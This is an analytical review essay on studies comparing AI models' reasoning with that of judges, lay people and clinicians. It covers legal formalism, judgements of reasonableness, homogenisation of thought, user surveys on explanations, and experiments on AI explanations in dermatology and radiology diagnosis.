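Sympathy may also affect models' judgments in other kinds of cases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for the *virtuous victim effect*, a tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. The effect was larger in the models than in people. So a model that ignores a defendant's remorse when it interprets a statute may still judge a victim's character too generously.

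Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used Klerman and Spamann's case about a car accident connected to both Kansas and Nebraska. Judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some had to use a firm rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to use a looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time under both the rule and the standard. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School summary.

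Posner and Saran take seriously the possibility that judges in both experiments were exercising discretion that the law needs, rather than making more mistakes than the models. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also argue that GPT-4o was probably worse than the judges because it decided like the students, and few people think students would make better judges.

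The argument isn't strong. Students lack experience of witnesses, lawyers and trials, and any of these gaps could make them worse than judges even if they are right to follow precedent.

The experiments also give the discretion reading little support. Nobody has explained why convicting a remorseful man of aiding murder would be a worse result than convicting a hateful one who did the same thing. If judges were using discretion in the car accident case, they should have departed from the expected answer mostly under the looser standard, since the firm rule left them almost no choice. They followed the law somewhat less often under the standard, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Klerman and Spamann also found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as if the older, firmer rule applied, which looks more like habit than a considered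 judgement about fairness.

But neither case is a good test of discretion, because following the law doesn't lead to a clearly unjust result in either. A better test would be the case of a tenant who faces eviction because she paid her rent a day late while in hospital. Many people would want a judge to look for a way around the rule, and a model that never departed from it would then seem worse.

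The two readings have different consequences for an AI that advises a judge. If judges are making mistakes, a formalist AI can catch them, while an AI that reasoned like the judge would miss them. If judges are exercising discretion properly, a formalist AI would keep pressing them to give it up. An AI could catch mistakes and still preserve discretion by reporting what the rule requires and leaving any exception to the judge, as long as she doesn't simply defer to the AI.

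### What models consider reasonable

Ordinary people's judgements matter more than judges' habits in deciding what is legally reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 models and about 250 people the same 25 questions about legally reasonable amounts, such as the reasonable length of a traffic stop. Thirteen of the questions came from earlier work by Kevin Tobia. Each model answered every question 20 times.

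The models' typical answers were often close to people's. The median for a traffic stop was 12 minutes among people and 15 among the models. But the models agreed with one another far more than people did. Nearly all said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, and nearly all priced a demonstration permit at $50. Patel and colleagues found that the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and on most of these the models' answers were closer together. In their view, the models were treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

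When asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and the models gave 90. For this question, it is hard to accept Patel and colleagues' statement that the models' typical answer was never wildly different from people's. The models also gave a longer limit on how long employers may stop former staff from working for competitors (12 months, compared with people's 6) and a lower figure for the share of profits carmakers should spend on extra safety features (5%, compared with 15%). Patel and colleagues suggest that models may favour governments and companies.

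A less sinister explanation is possible, at least for detention. US law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, so the models may have been recalling the statute. Similarly, 12 months may be a common period in such employment contracts. A model trained on many laws and contracts may lean too far towards what is normal over what would be ideal, which would still favour whoever writes them.

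The models' answers were also slightly more similar to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.706 with people who had a bachelor's degree and 0.687 with people who didn't. These groups differed reliably from each other on only three of the 25 questions, so there was little room for the models' answers to match one group better than another.

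Similar amounts could still come from different norms, like those that ordinary people and economists use to judge negligence. Arbel (2025) found in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* that models, like most people, gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency.

Whose reasoning an AI resembles depends on the question and the model. Economists often say that a company should break a contract if it would gain more by doing so than it would have to pay in damages, while many other people think it should keep its promise. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract would become profitable at about $2,001. GPT-5 then recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time.

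All three models had the same facts and did the same arithmetic, so they probably differed in their norms. A small business owner who asks one of them for advice won't know that another would have told her the opposite. This difference between models is much larger than any that researchers have found between Chinese and English prompts. It comes from choices the developers made in training, perhaps without thinking about contracts.

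### Whether AI narrows the range of human reasoning

Sourati and colleagues argue that widespread use of similar models will make people reason more alike. In their account, models learn mostly from text by English speakers in rich countries, and training them to predict the next word favours common phrasings over rare ones. Millions of people then use the same few models and gradually pick up the models' habits. Some of what these people write, along with text that models generate, becomes training data for the next models, which makes their output even less varied.

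There is good evidence for parts of this. Besides the narrow range of answers about what is reasonable, Patel and colleagues cite a large test of open-ended questions by Liwei Jiang and others, in which different companies' models gave strikingly similar responses. And models do influence what people write while they are using them. Three of the studies that Sourati and colleagues review are especially relevant:

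- Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked Indian participants to write about topics such as food. With AI suggestions, their essays became more like those of Americans and lost details specific to India.
- Barrett Anderson and colleagues found that people produced more ideas with ChatGPT, and more detailed ones, but that the ideas were more alike.
- Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write social media posts with a model that favoured one side of an issue. In a survey afterwards, the writers' own opinions had moved towards the model's.

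None of these studies shows that people *reason* more alike after they stop using the model. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about her grandmother's cooking may still think about the cooking as she did before. The third study comes closest because it measured opinions after participants had finished writing, but people's opinions can change without any change in how they form them.

Sourati and colleagues suggest that people may come to see explicit, step-by-step reasoning as the only correct kind, because models present their answers that way, and that intuitive or associative reasoning will decline. This is mostly conjecture, and they acknowledge that no long-term studies have tracked how people's reasoning changes. A direct test would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for a year, then ask everyone to sort flowers or evaluate arguments without it. If the conjecture is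 right, the chatbot users' answers should vary less than the other group's.

The contract test gives some reason to doubt that everyone will converge on one style. People who use GPT-5 and people who use Claude may pick up different norms, which would divide them by provider. This division wouldn't preserve the existing variety, since there are many more ways of reasoning than there are leading AI companies.

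It's also unclear how much of the variety is worth keeping. If chatbots taught every gynaecologist to interpret a positive test correctly, the doctors would reason more alike and their patients would be better off. But losing the Menominee fishermen's habit of grouping fish by habitat would be a loss, because it is useful for different questions than grouping them by biological family. People who rely on the same algorithm also make its mistakes at the same time. Sourati and colleagues, citing work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, note that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available.

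### What a matching answer can show

Nearly all of these tests compare answers, but two reasoners can give the same answer for different reasons, as with the physician and the kidney-allocation system that counts points. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this problem, because its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

A model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. Psychology textbooks often describe holistic reasoning in China, so a model could produce the expected pattern by repeating them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* deals with this by changing the details of published scenarios. But memorization probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's formalism. The published finding was that judges responded to sympathy, so recalling it should have made GPT-4o more like the judges.

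Shared mistakes are better evidence of similar reasoning than shared correct answers, because there are usually many ways to reach a correct answer but fewer ways to make the same mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models simple questions about everyday situations. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often get this wrong. People also did worse on questions about a painting to the north of someone than on geometrically identical questions about a city to the north.

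The accuracy of one small model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, closely followed people's accuracy across question types, with a correlation of 0.89. The match was only moderate for individual questions of the same type. People's mistakes weren't just carelessness, because a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and gave reasons for them.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models and found some neurons (the small computing units in a network) that responded to the particular things in a question, such as soup or a stove, and others that responded to its abstract structure. When they disrupted these neurons, they found that the ones responding to particular things were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. So the models seem to get human-like answers by matching familiar patterns, even though they also represent the abstract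 structure.

That is much stronger evidence about how a model reasons than any comparison of answers. It is weaker evidence about how people reason, because the study didn't disrupt their neurons. Studdiford and Lupyan think that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on matching patterns. This is plausible, but people could make the same mistakes for another reason, such as taking the question as a hint that the stove must matter. The study also compared the models with an average of many people, so a model that resembles the average may still be a poor match for any particular user.

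More capable models, such as GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, answered less like people. They got 87% and 90% of the questions right, compared with 71% for people. Similarly, in *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made none of the errors that judges and some other models made. GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 are among the newest models in these studies, and developers have since released stronger ones. If the trend has continued, the leading models of late 2026 probably resemble people even less on questions that have a right answer. On questions without a right answer, such as whether to break a contract, there is no reason to expect greater capability to make models agree with one another or with any particular group of people.

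## Surveys and interviews on what people want from an AI's reasoning

If the leading AI models are becoming less human in how they reason, it matters whether their users mind. Keswani and colleagues think many will mind when the stakes are high, and they ran a survey to support their case for cognitive alignment.

### Choosing between three kinds of AI

Keswani and colleagues recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded eight who answered unusually fast or slowly. Everyone read about three kinds of AI:

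- A *process-hidden* AI can't accurately report how it reached its output.
- A *machine-reasoning* AI reports this accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign to human ways of thinking and is very different from the participant's own.
- A *human-reasoning* AI also reports this accurately, and its reasoning mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

Participants had to assume that all three were equally accurate, then choose one for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning AI for five of the tasks, which included advice on a moral dilemma, allocating scarce medical resources, bail or parole, and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the machine-reasoning AI for fixing software errors, assessing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud.

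These answers don't show that people want an AI that reasons as they do. Someone who distrusts her own judgement might choose the human-reasoning AI because a thoughtful, informed person would do better than she would. Some participants may also have just picked the option that sounded nicest, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" isn't.

The survey also asked whether participants could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. Unsurprisingly, 86.6% could. Many said they wanted to know how the AI had reached its conclusion, which the machine-reasoning AI would also have told them. Others wanted reasons they could repeat to someone else, such as a student's parents. Only a few mentioned wanting an AI that thinks like them.

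Later questions asked directly about similarity. Participants imagined a self-driving car that has to choose whom to endanger in an unavoidable crash, and a hospital AI that allocates kidneys. Just over a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide similarly to how they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter considered it very desirable. More than half also wanted the AI to correct errors and biases they would be prone to themselves. Many people therefore seem to want an improved version of their own reasoning, which is close to what cognitive alignment is meant to provide.

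For the same two scenarios, participants ranked six systems. Two of these were easy to understand and impossible to modify, and differed only in whether the AI reasoned the way the participant would want to decide. The one that did came second overall, and the other came no higher than fourth. Participants also preferred the system with familiar reasoning to one that they could modify but that reasoned in an unfamiliar way. This suggests that they valued similarity itself, not just as a way to understand or control the AI. But they had to assume that all six systems matched their own decisions equally often, so the ranking can't show how much accuracy they would give up for familiar reasoning.

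Participants also thought of high-stakes and low-stakes situations of their own, and rated how much certain qualities would increase their trust in an AI, from 0 to 5. Every quality mattered more when the stakes were high, but some increased much more than others:

| Quality of the AI | Average increase from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects the user's errors and biases | 0.76 |
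| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 |

As Keswani and colleagues say, people care more about an AI reasoning the way they do when the stakes are high, but this preference increased the least. The same people's desire for clear explanations and for correction grew about twice as much.

### What clinicians and patients want explained

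Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do stakeholder needs differ?*, used scenarios to compare clinicians and patients and found that their different motives for wanting an explanation led to different requirements. They then designed a separate interface for each group, and both groups' choices and comments supported the designs.

*The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026) reports interviews about chatbots that screen people for dementia and similar conditions. The people being screened and their carers expected an overall result and some advice, while clinicians wanted details of the screening so they could check the result. The groups differ mainly in their goals, so the AI can answer a different question for each group without changing how it reasons.

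The groups may also judge an AI against different alternatives. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, found that patients compared the AI with having no information, while physicians compared it with adequate clinical care. Patients tended to trust the AI if it seemed helpful and responded well to what they wrote. This is a little worrying because a developer can make an AI better in both respects without improving its advice. The comparison between the groups is loose, since patients described their own experiences while physicians rated a selected set of answers. Both groups thought the AI was bad at emotional support. One physician complained that it answers a terrified patient with stock lines such as "stay positive".

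Patients also disagree with each other. Some of those interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* wanted to understand an AI's decisions, and others were happy to rely on doctors and regulators. *From Dyad to Triad* (2026) reports that even three stroke survivors disagreed about how much detail they wanted and whom to trust.

Many patients may want a person to explain decisions made with AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 31 of 42 patients said it was important for a health professional to explain how a decision was made from an AI's result. If so, the AI mostly needs to give reasons that the professional can understand and pass on. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* were unsure whether patients would prefer explainable AI, and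 one thought that explaining things made patients more anxious nine times out of ten.

Clinicians seem to like explanations that fit their own thinking. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two cases from a tool that predicts up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. Each case came with two explanations, produced by different methods, that listed the three factors contributing most to the prediction. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second method didn't list that sign.

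Twelve of the 14 clinicians mentioned trusting a tool more when it agrees with how they think. But the conflicting explanations didn't bother them much as long as the prediction was right, and six said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation wasn't great, because the staff would have to work out what was wrong with the patient anyway.

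However, Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the prediction was correct, so the interviews can't show whether a familiar explanation would make a false alarm harder to notice. On a real ward, nobody knows in advance whether a prediction is correct.

An AI may serve clinicians better by helping them do their own reasoning. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built an AI to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy from videos. The clinicians wanted to know which parts of a video had raised the predicted risk, so that they could watch those parts again and judge for themselves. The developers had assumed they would want a technical account of the model. One clinician pointed out that she would be accountable for the decision. An AI like this doesn't have to reason as she does, as long as it accurately reports which parts of the video it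 relied on.

Developers may not realize on their own what users want from an AI's reasoning. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) studied 112 developers and clinicians in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*. They found that developers aimed to make the model interpretable, while clinicians wanted its output to be clinically plausible.

### How judges use counterfactual explanations

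Counterfactual explanations, which the EU's highest court suggested for the customer who was refused a phone contract, are solutions to a small search problem. If a system f receives the input x, and someone wants to know what would have led to a different output y′, the problem is to

find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = y′

Suppose a bail system recommends weekly visits and a curfew for a man who has missed two court dates, but would have recommended a monthly phone call if he had missed only one. The explanation is then "one missed court date instead of two".

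In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested such explanations on eight sitting judges in two US states. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age, current charge and criminal history. The judges thought aloud while deciding realistic but invented cases. For each case they saw the system's recommendation and then a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient.

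The researchers wanted to know whether this would help judges notice when a recommendation depended heavily on one fact. For example, if a single old conviction made the difference between high and low risk, a judge might ask what the conviction was for. But the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One thought a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. Several were confused because the same defendant seemed to have become both more and less risky. In a real court, this mistake could put someone in jail because of a conviction he doesn't have.

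Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them. The paper's title quotes a judge who saw no reason to change a decision because of something that hadn't happened. After the first four judges, Yacoby and colleagues added a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of the next four could then describe the explanations well, but they still didn't use them. Only one of the eight judges described a use for them. This judge would wonder what was going on with the system if changing one fact moved the recommendation by several steps.

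Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Judges often reason about hypotheticals, such as whether a pedestrian would still have been hurt if the driver had been careful. But those hypotheticals are about what a person could have done, while the ones in the study changed a defendant's fixed history to reveal something about the software. Their explanation is plausible, but the study had only eight judges and no comparison group. People without legal training may also focus on the actual defendant and ignore hypothetical versions of him when they have to decide what happens to him.

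A defendant might find the same explanation more useful. The judge has to decide on the facts as they are, but the defendant wants to know which facts are worth disputing or changing. If he was in hospital on one of the two court dates, he knows that disputing that entry could change the recommendation. But he can't change his age or his real convictions, so the explanation is less useful to him than a similar one would be to a loan applicant who learns that paying off a credit card would get her the loan.

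A court may also blame him for the result because he knew what would have improved it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that a sense of understanding and control isn't enough to make people responsible for an algorithm's decisions about them.

Judges may not use these systems the way they say they do. Some of the eight judges said they mostly looked at the details of the case, but then described deferring to the recommendation in certain cases. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed other judges who use the Public Safety Assessment. These judges described a tension between the assessment's statistics and their own attempts to learn about defendants' lives. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts and found that they used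 risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. An AI designed to give judges the reasons they want might therefore help them justify decisions they have already made.

### What people want when the decision is about them

These three studies report judges' views of risk scores. Esthappan also interviewed pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, but not defendants.

The survey by Keswani and colleagues gives a little evidence about what defendants want. Its bail question was about an AI that determines "your eligibility for parole or bail", so participants had to imagine being judged themselves. A majority chose the human-reasoning AI. But people actually in jail might answer differently, and might care more about getting out than about how the AI reasons.

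Job-seekers are also decision subjects when an algorithm assesses them. *Information That Matters* (2024) suggests that experts might ask how such a system is designed, while job-seekers might ask about the beliefs behind its use. For instance, a job-seeker may want to know why an employment agency thinks it should score people at all. An explanation of her score would not answer that question, whatever reasoning style it used.

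Members of the public in several countries, including Germany and Finland, raised similar concerns in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020). One German participant said that even if a computer recommends a new hip, the decision depends on how much the person is suffering. Another participant liked being able to go to three institutions that might apply different criteria. That person would lose this advantage if all three adopted the same AI, even one that reasoned exactly as they did. Adapting an AI's explanations to these participants' reasoning styles would not give them the say in the decision or the option of going elsewhere that they wanted.

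### Who takes part in this research

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to mid-2022 that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. Almost half of the studies didn't report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 had participants only from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, 9 had participants only from other countries, and 11 had both. Half of the 107 included people from the United States.

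In 75 of these 107 studies, Peters and Carman found at least one claim about people or users in general, even though 63 of those 75 had only WEIRD participants. Their test was strict, because a study failed it for a single unqualified sentence such as "users prefer short explanations", which many researchers would probably have qualified if asked. But only 13 of all 206 papers contained any sign that the researchers were aware culture might affect how well their results generalise.

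Literature reviews had the same problem. Of 34 reviews, 28 didn't mention that people from different cultures might need different explanations, and 28 made claims that went beyond the people studied. Peters and Carman quote one example from Miller's survey of research on explanation, so some of its conclusions about what people want may also need testing outside the West.

Peters and Carman think that the bias affects how designers write explanations. An app that sets exercises might tell a user that it *thinks* an exercise matches their level, or that the exercise suited most users at that level. They suspect that many Westerners would prefer the first explanation, and that many people in cultures that emphasize roles and relationships more would prefer the second. None of the 206 studies tested this.

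The difference could be small, like the one Klein and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment on judging an essay's author. Someone who attributes a robbery to the robber's poverty may not want software to explain itself by its social role. But designers can't assume the difference is small, and testing it would be cheap.

### What a stated preference can establish

Surveys and interviews are a reasonable way to find out whether people will accept an AI, which is most of what Keswani and colleagues need to know for their claim about which AIs people will delegate to. But people don't always act on their preferences. Participants in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* trusted clinicians less when an AI helped them make predictions, and preferred simple risk calculators that follow rules. Yet participants said they were just as likely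 to follow the advice when the clinician used an AI, though this was only a prediction about their own behaviour.

A person's preference is enough to settle some choices. If a patient wants less detail, or wants her doctor to explain the result instead of a chatbot, there is usually no reason to overrule her. But a preference for a familiar kind of argument doesn't make the argument better, and a judge's preference can't settle what a defendant is owed. Experiments are also needed to find out whether the explanations people prefer help them make better decisions.

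People also can't reliably identify a faithful explanation by reading it. More than half of the participants in the survey by Keswani and colleagues considered truthful explanations essential or very desirable, at least for self-driving cars and kidney allocation. In most of the survey, the descriptions specified which AIs reported their reasoning accurately, so participants didn't have to worry about being misled. Real users see only the explanation, and a false one may sound more like their own thinking than a true one. If a company lets users pick the explanation they like best, they may well get explanations that are less truthful than they wanted. To respect users' preference for truthfulness, the company has to test whether the explanations are faithful before letting users choose between them.

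## Experiments on fitting explanations to the user

People can say which explanation they like, but a hospital also needs to know which one helps. An explanation may improve a patient's *decisions*, so that she has a biopsy when a mole is dangerous and skips it when it isn't. It may improve her *understanding*, so that she could judge the next mole better without the AI. Or it may only improve her *satisfaction*, meaning how much she likes, trusts or accepts the advice. Satisfaction is the easiest of the three to measure.

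### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared how lay people and professionals respond to different kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. It included 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, who each judged 12 photographs of skin. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of advice:

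- **Prediction only:** the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was.
- **Heatmap:** the diagnosis, with the parts of the photograph that contributed to it highlighted.
- **Similar images:** the diagnosis, with three other photographs that had the same diagnosis.
- **Text:** the diagnosis, with a short list of reasons written by a language model.

They also varied when people saw the advice. Some made their own diagnosis first, while others saw the advice straight away and reconsidered after it disappeared.

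The lay people had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, then had to say whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about exactly ten of every person's 12 photographs. On average, people were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% of the time with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of advice:

| Advice | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
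|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People who read the text followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Following a machine's wrong advice is called *automation bias*. When the AI was wrong, the text caused a significantly larger drop than the prediction alone, though the overall differences between the four kinds of advice could be due to chance.

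The drop of 21.1 points sounds like a good reason not to give lay people text, but it has to be weighed against how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected change in accuracy is

text: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

prediction only: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

The text is the better choice on average when p is above about 58%. In the experiment p was 83%, so the text was better if the figures in the table are right. A more accurate AI would increase the text's advantage, as long as people kept responding to the advice in the same way.

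But average accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary visit to the doctor. Nearly all the lay people's improvement came from harmless moles, where their accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore prevented some false alarms but didn't make people noticeably better at finding cancer.

The quality of the reasons also mattered less than it should have. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations, and among those they rated poorly, text still raised people's accuracy by about 12 points more than heatmaps and 9 points more than similar images when the AI was right. Readers probably responded to being given reasons at all. When the AI was wrong, people who read text were also worse at judging which of their own answers to trust.

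### Where the text came from

A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote the reasons for the diagnoses. Xu and colleagues gave it each photograph and the diagnostic program's answer, and told it to explain the diagnosis without asking whether the diagnosis was right. In one case, the diagnostic program had mistaken a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A lay person who looked at the photograph could easily have thought this confirmed the diagnosis.

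These texts were justifications, with no guarantee that they were faithful explanations. GPT-4V was also instructed to be as brief as possible and to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues admit may have made it sound more confident. The experiment therefore shows what happens when lay people read confident, one-sided reasons, but not how they would respond to a text that also gave the evidence against the diagnosis, or to one that reported what the first program had relied on.

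The text was already adapted to its readers. GPT-4V had to write the public's version for a lay person, using the warning signs those participants had just learned, and the professionals' version for a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology. Putting the reasons in familiar terms didn't protect lay people from bad advice, and it may have made the advice more convincing. The experiment can't show whether it did, because nobody received the text meant for the other audience.

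### Whether doctors resist bad advice

The physicians had a much harder task than the lay people. They had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the photographs covered 34 conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right about 79% of the time, raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

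The physicians gained least from text (17.7 points) and most from the prediction alone (25.8 points). This is the reverse of the order for lay people, but the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. The lead author, Orson Xu, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

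That may be true, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence for it. Bad advice could greatly lower the accuracy of the lay people, who were right about 70% of the time on their own, but not that of the physicians, who were nearly always wrong on their own. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would score the same as one who ignored the AI. Showing that physicians resist bad advice would require counting how often they adopted the AI's particular mistake.

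To address the difference between the tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the medical students the physicians' task. The proportion of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. But the researchers called a participant deferential if she gave correct answers only when the AI was right. A student who knew little dermatology could meet this definition without following the AI, because she couldn't diagnose the photographs the AI got wrong.

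The same problem affects a more worrying result, that lay people who deferred to the AI had been right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but people who are good at judging moles are more likely to answer correctly in at least one of the two cases the AI got wrong, and anyone who does so is non-deferential by definition. So the measure would produce some of this gap even if skill had no effect on deference.

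The text did help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with the text. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this may matter even if her own diagnoses are no better.

The order of advice made no difference to final accuracy in either group. More people were classed as deferential when the AI's diagnosis came first, and the increase was largest, at 19 points, among physicians who read text. The evidence is weaker for lay people, whose average increase of 8.4 points was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu calls the effect a form of automation bias, and he and his colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

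They also recommend adapting explanations to the user's expertise. For lay people, they suggest replacing text with something less like a story, such as similar images. For doctors, they suggest a brief reason in routine cases and more evidence when the doctor and the AI disagree. These ideas are sensible, but the experiment didn't test any system that adapted this way. Similar images look safer than text for lay people, but they still led them to follow wrong advice more than showing the prediction alone did.

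### Reasons that dermatologists would give

If doctors check an AI's reasons against what they know, reasons given in their own terms should be easier to check. Chanda and colleagues tested this idea in a 2024 study of a melanoma system that marks dermatologists' own criteria on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without help, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the diagnoses, and 73.2% with the explanations added. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

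The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18% without clearly improving their accuracy, which is a concern for a medical device. The clinicians also agreed with the AI's mistakes slightly more often (67.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% before), though this too could be chance.

The 2025 eye-tracking study was more encouraging, with explanations improving accuracy by 2.8 points. Its system was more accurate than the earlier one and gave only the reason it was most confident of, instead of every reason it had found. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the earlier system's longer explanations may have confused people. However, the dermatologists always judged the images with plain advice first and then again with explanations, so the second look may have helped a little by itself. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved,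 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The 2024 study also measured how closely the AI's reasons matched each clinician's. Before seeing any advice, the clinicians had chosen features from a list to explain their own diagnoses. The overlap between two sets of reasons is

overlap = 2 × (number of shared reasons) ÷ (total number of reasons in both sets)

If a clinician gives three reasons, the AI gives two, and they have one in common, the overlap is (2 × 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between the AI and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image.

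By this measure, the AI's reasons resembled a dermatologist's about as much as another dermatologist's would, which isn't very much. Dermatologists share a vocabulary and a list of accepted features, but they still cite mostly different features for the same mole. An AI can therefore meet the profession's standards and still give different reasons from the doctor using it.

The AI may not need to match a clinician's reasons, either. When clinicians and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, the clinicians trusted it only slightly more if their reasons overlapped with the AI's (a correlation of 0.09). This is a fairly direct test of whether familiar reasons increase trust, but it compared only which features each cited, and two people can cite the same feature and weigh it very differently.

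Expertise had no consistent effect across the two studies. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used it did worse with explanations than with plain advice. In the 2025 study, years in practice made no difference. The studies measured experience differently, and a doctor can practise for decades without using dermoscopy much.

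### Copying the form of clinical reasoning

A doctor who isn't sure what is wrong usually writes a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. An AI matching a doctor's reasoning style might do the same. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no help, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

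The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. The brief answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, and either gain could be due to chance. The list helped least, although it was the format most like ordinary clinical practice. The lists and the step-by-step explanations were both around 200 words long, so length doesn't explain the difference between them.

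Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time. When shown step-by-step reasoning, they followed wrong advice 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues think seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists notice mistakes.

Radiologists who saw brief answers had almost no reasoning to examine, yet they followed wrong advice only 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as those who saw every step, which counts against this explanation. The list seems to have made mistakes harder to reject, but there is little sign that step-by-step reasoning made them easier to reject than a brief answer did. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format.

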